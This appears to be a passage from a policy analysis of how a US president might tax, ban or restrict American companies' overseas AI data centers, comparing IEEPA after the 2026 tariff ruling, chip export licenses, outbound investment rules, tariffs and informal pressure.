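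The Democratic plans would reduce Ohio's advantage. Ending the immediate deduction would cut it to $70 million. Wyden's receipts tax would also cost the Ohio site nearly $200 million a year at first, judging by the Carnegie revenue figures and the 4% rate that Lautz and colleagues use as an illustration. They calculate that a 4% tax on receipts can take 40% of a company's profit, or 200% if its margins are very thin.

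Companies often hold foreign servers through a local subsidiary, which changes how they are taxed. The United States taxes the subsidiary's income at a reduced rate and gives credit for most of the foreign tax, so a company paying Finland's ordinary corporate tax would usually owe little additional US tax. Until 2026, the law also exempted a 10% return on a subsidiary's buildings and equipment abroad, which rewarded companies for having them there, but Trump's 2025 tax act ended that exemption. A penalty would have to cover subsidiaries too, or companies would use them to avoid it.

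### Emergency powers after the tariff ruling

The broadest law a president could try to use is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). It applies once he declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. He can then regulate, prevent or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest.

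Trump used IEEPA in 2025 to put tariffs on goods from nearly every country. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a tariff is a tax, and that a power to "regulate" imports doesn't include a power to tax them. The government couldn't point to any statute in which the word "regulate" included the power to tax. The act covers exports in the same words as imports, so the government's reading would also have let the president tax exports, which the Constitution forbids.

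Roberts and two other justices in the majority added that Congress would not grant so large a power in vague language, a principle known as the major questions doctrine. The other three in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough to decide the case.

The ruling concerned tariffs, but its reasoning would almost certainly rule out a presidential tax on data centers too. In *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the law firm Paul, Weiss interprets the decision as based on the difference between regulating and taxing, and that difference doesn't depend on what the president wants to tax.

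A ban has better legal prospects than a tax because IEEPA contains the word "prohibit". The government had argued that a president who can block imports entirely must also be able to take a milder step, such as taxing them. The Court replied that tariffs are "different in kind, not degree" from the powers in the act. So a president might be able to forbid Google from buying land in Finland but not to tax the purchase. At the news conference, Trump withdrew the ban and instead offered the tax, which he can't impose alone.

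Presidents have stopped Americans from investing abroad before. Bill Clinton barred new investment in Iran in 1995, and Joe Biden did the same for Russia in 2022, both under IEEPA. Presidents have restricted investment in friendly countries less often, but Lyndon Johnson did so on 1 January 1968. He limited how much capital American companies could send to their foreign operations, with the tightest limits on continental Western Europe, because too many dollars were leaving the United States. He relied on an older emergency law that IEEPA later replaced in peacetime. The controls lasted until 1974.

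A company that defied an IEEPA ban could face a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, or $20 billion on a $10 billion site. That would fit Trump's phrase "tremendous penalties", but it would be a punishment for breaking the law. If he instead sold companies permission to build, the payment would look much like the tax the Court ruled out.

The company would probably argue that a data center in an allied country is not an unusual threat, and that Congress never clearly gave presidents control over American construction worldwide. Judges rarely second-guess a declaration of emergency, so the second argument looks stronger. IEEPA also protects the exchange of "informational materials", an exception that federal judges used in 2020 to block Trump's restrictions on TikTok. In *Learning Resources*, the Court declined to define the outer limits of the president's power over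 imports, and it had no reason to discuss construction abroad. A ban is legally possible, but it might not survive a court challenge.

A ban would also be a poor way to keep AI from China. The government would have to describe the danger in its emergency declaration, and if that danger came from Chinese customers, it would exist at only some of the banned sites.

### Export licenses for the chips

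Trump could block chip shipments to overseas data centers without restricting the data centers themselves. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses to send sensitive goods abroad and refuse to grant them. Morrison Foerster points out that the November rule on remote access kept this control's worldwide reach, so it still covers chips made in Taiwan.

To carry out the threat, the department could require American companies to get a license before putting advanced chips in their own foreign data centers. The November rule does the opposite, exempting American-owned companies from a license in five countries with a high risk of smuggling. The requirement would work slowly at sites already in use, because owners could keep running their existing chips until they became obsolete.

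The department could not charge for the license, because the act says that "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application. The Congressional Research Service considers it debatable whether this also forbids collecting the money under another law, as Trump does with his 25% charge on H200 chips bound for China. It found no court decision interpreting the ban on fees.

Licenses are probably the hardest of these tools to fight in court, because the 2018 act exempts most of the department's decisions from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies. A company could still argue that the department had gone beyond the act, whose purpose is to keep goods from adding to another country's military strength. Google would have a fairly good case for its data centers in Finland, since it would be sending the chips to itself.

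A license can also carry conditions, so it is easier to tailor to the China argument. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Lawmakers Call for Robust Export Controls in AI Regulations* reports that two senators asked the administration in 2025 to keep incentives for companies to hold most of their frontier-training capacity in the United States. The senators also wanted strong security at data centers overseas, and a company could meet both requests while still building one in Finland.

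### Rules on investment abroad

The United States has rules on outbound investment, meaning money that Americans put into foreign businesses. Biden created them by executive order in 2023, using IEEPA, and Congress gave them their own statute in December 2025. Investors must report certain deals in advanced chips, quantum computing and AI, and are barred from making others.

These rules fit the China argument, but they don't cover the projects Trump complained about. The statute targets China, Russia, Iran and a few other adversaries. It could affect an American company that partnered with a Chinese-controlled data center operator in Malaysia, but not a site that Google builds for itself in Finland without such a partner. Trump would need either a new statute adding allies to the list or a new emergency order, and the order would raise the same problems with IEEPA again.

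### Tariffs on something else

Tariffs apply to imports, and a data center in Finland isn't imported, so Trump could use tariffs only by taxing something else the company imports. Section 232, the legal basis for his 25% chip tariff, clearly allows duties, unlike IEEPA. He could deny that tariff's exemption for American data centers to any company that also builds abroad. A company with one project in Finland would then pay $5 billion in tariffs on $20 billion of servers imported for its American sites.

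The penalty would fall on construction in the United States, which Trump wants to increase. CCIA, a technology lobby group, argues that a 15.6% rise in American costs would make Canada, Ireland, the Nordic countries and the Gulf more attractive places to build, because the hyperscalers already have campuses there.

Tying a tariff on servers to overseas data centers would also invite a lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service has already questioned whether the charge on H200 chips adjusts imports, since it may be meant to collect a fee on exports to China. A tariff on servers in Ohio that depended on a data center in Finland would have an even weaker connection to the danger from imports.

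Other tariff laws have their own limits, several of which Roberts listed in the opinion. One allows a surcharge of up to 15% for 150 days, and another requires an investigation into a foreign government's trade practices. Trump could try to use the second law against Finland or the European Union, but the tariff would fall on Finnish exporters and their American customers. TaxProf Blog's *Mocking Up the Digital Services Tax War Games* (2026) casts doubt on a similar threat, a 100% tariff on countries that tax American technology companies' digital services, partly because the Court now reads the president's tariff powers strictly.

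### Pressure without a new rule

Trump may not need a statute if companies give in first. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, describes how he threatened to withhold subsidies from chipmakers and impose 100% tariffs, then backed off when they promised to produce more in the United States. The hyperscalers depend on his government for permits, merger approvals and chip licenses. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle also share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

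A 1949 law lets presidents set rules for federal contractors to promote "economy and efficiency". Biden used it to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19, but appeals courts blocked the order in much of the country. A rule against building data centers in allied countries would have less to do with efficient purchasing than the vaccine requirement did. A private warning to a company that its contract was at risk would give a court less to examine than a formal rule would.

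The government's 2025 deal with Nvidia and AMD shows how such bargains can avoid court review. The companies agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licenses. Law professor Orde Kittrie warned that only Congress can levy taxes, according to Penn CERL, a law and ethics center at the University of Pennsylvania. But in Reason's *Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales* (2025), Clark Packard of the libertarian Cato Institute said the deal was likely legal under the rules on export taxes, though he saw serious problems with a president imposing a tax at all.

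A chip company has little reason to sue to settle the question, because the government could respond to losing by refusing the company's licenses, as the Congressional Research Service explains in discussing the later H200 arrangement. A hyperscaler threatened over a data center in Finland would be in a similar position if it also wanted approval to export chips to Qatar.

Informal pressure is the quickest way to stop a single project, and probably the most likely to affect Google's. But it could just as easily lead Google to promise investment in the United States while going ahead with the Finnish site. That would serve Trump's aim of creating jobs at home but would not affect Chinese access to chips.

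### A general penalty or targeted controls

The government could regulate particular customers, countries or uses instead of penalizing every American company that builds data centers abroad. The Commerce Department already has the legal power to do much of this.

| What triggers the control | Likely legal route | Effect on a site Google uses itself in Finland | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American company builds abroad | A new tax, or an emergency ban | Google pays or can't build | Foreign-owned sites that rent to Chinese companies |
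| A Chinese company rents the chips | Export licenses | None | Customers that hide their owners |
| The site is in a risky country | Export licenses | None unless the government lists Finland | Smugglers who move to an unlisted country |
| The site trains frontier models | License conditions | Google trains its largest models elsewhere | Good models trained at smaller sites |

The control on customers fits the China argument best. At the Abilene ratio, the $10 billion site would hold about 100,000 chips. Under the November rule, the owner could provide Chinese companies with the equivalent of about 330 Nvidia B200s, roughly 0.3% of the site, before it needed a license. The rest could serve hospitals, banks and Google's own products. A general tax would apply to the whole site, and a company that paid it could keep renting to China unless some other rule stopped it.

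Controls on countries are cruder, but officials can enforce them without knowing much about each customer. They make sense against smuggling, which depends on local resellers and ports. Controls on use are the hardest to enforce, because inspectors would have trouble telling training from inference.

The government could also control the export of the models themselves. Biden's Diffusion Rule created an export-control category for the weights of advanced AI models, so companies might have needed a license to send them abroad. That would have directly addressed the risk of someone stealing the weights from a foreign data center. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule removed the category.
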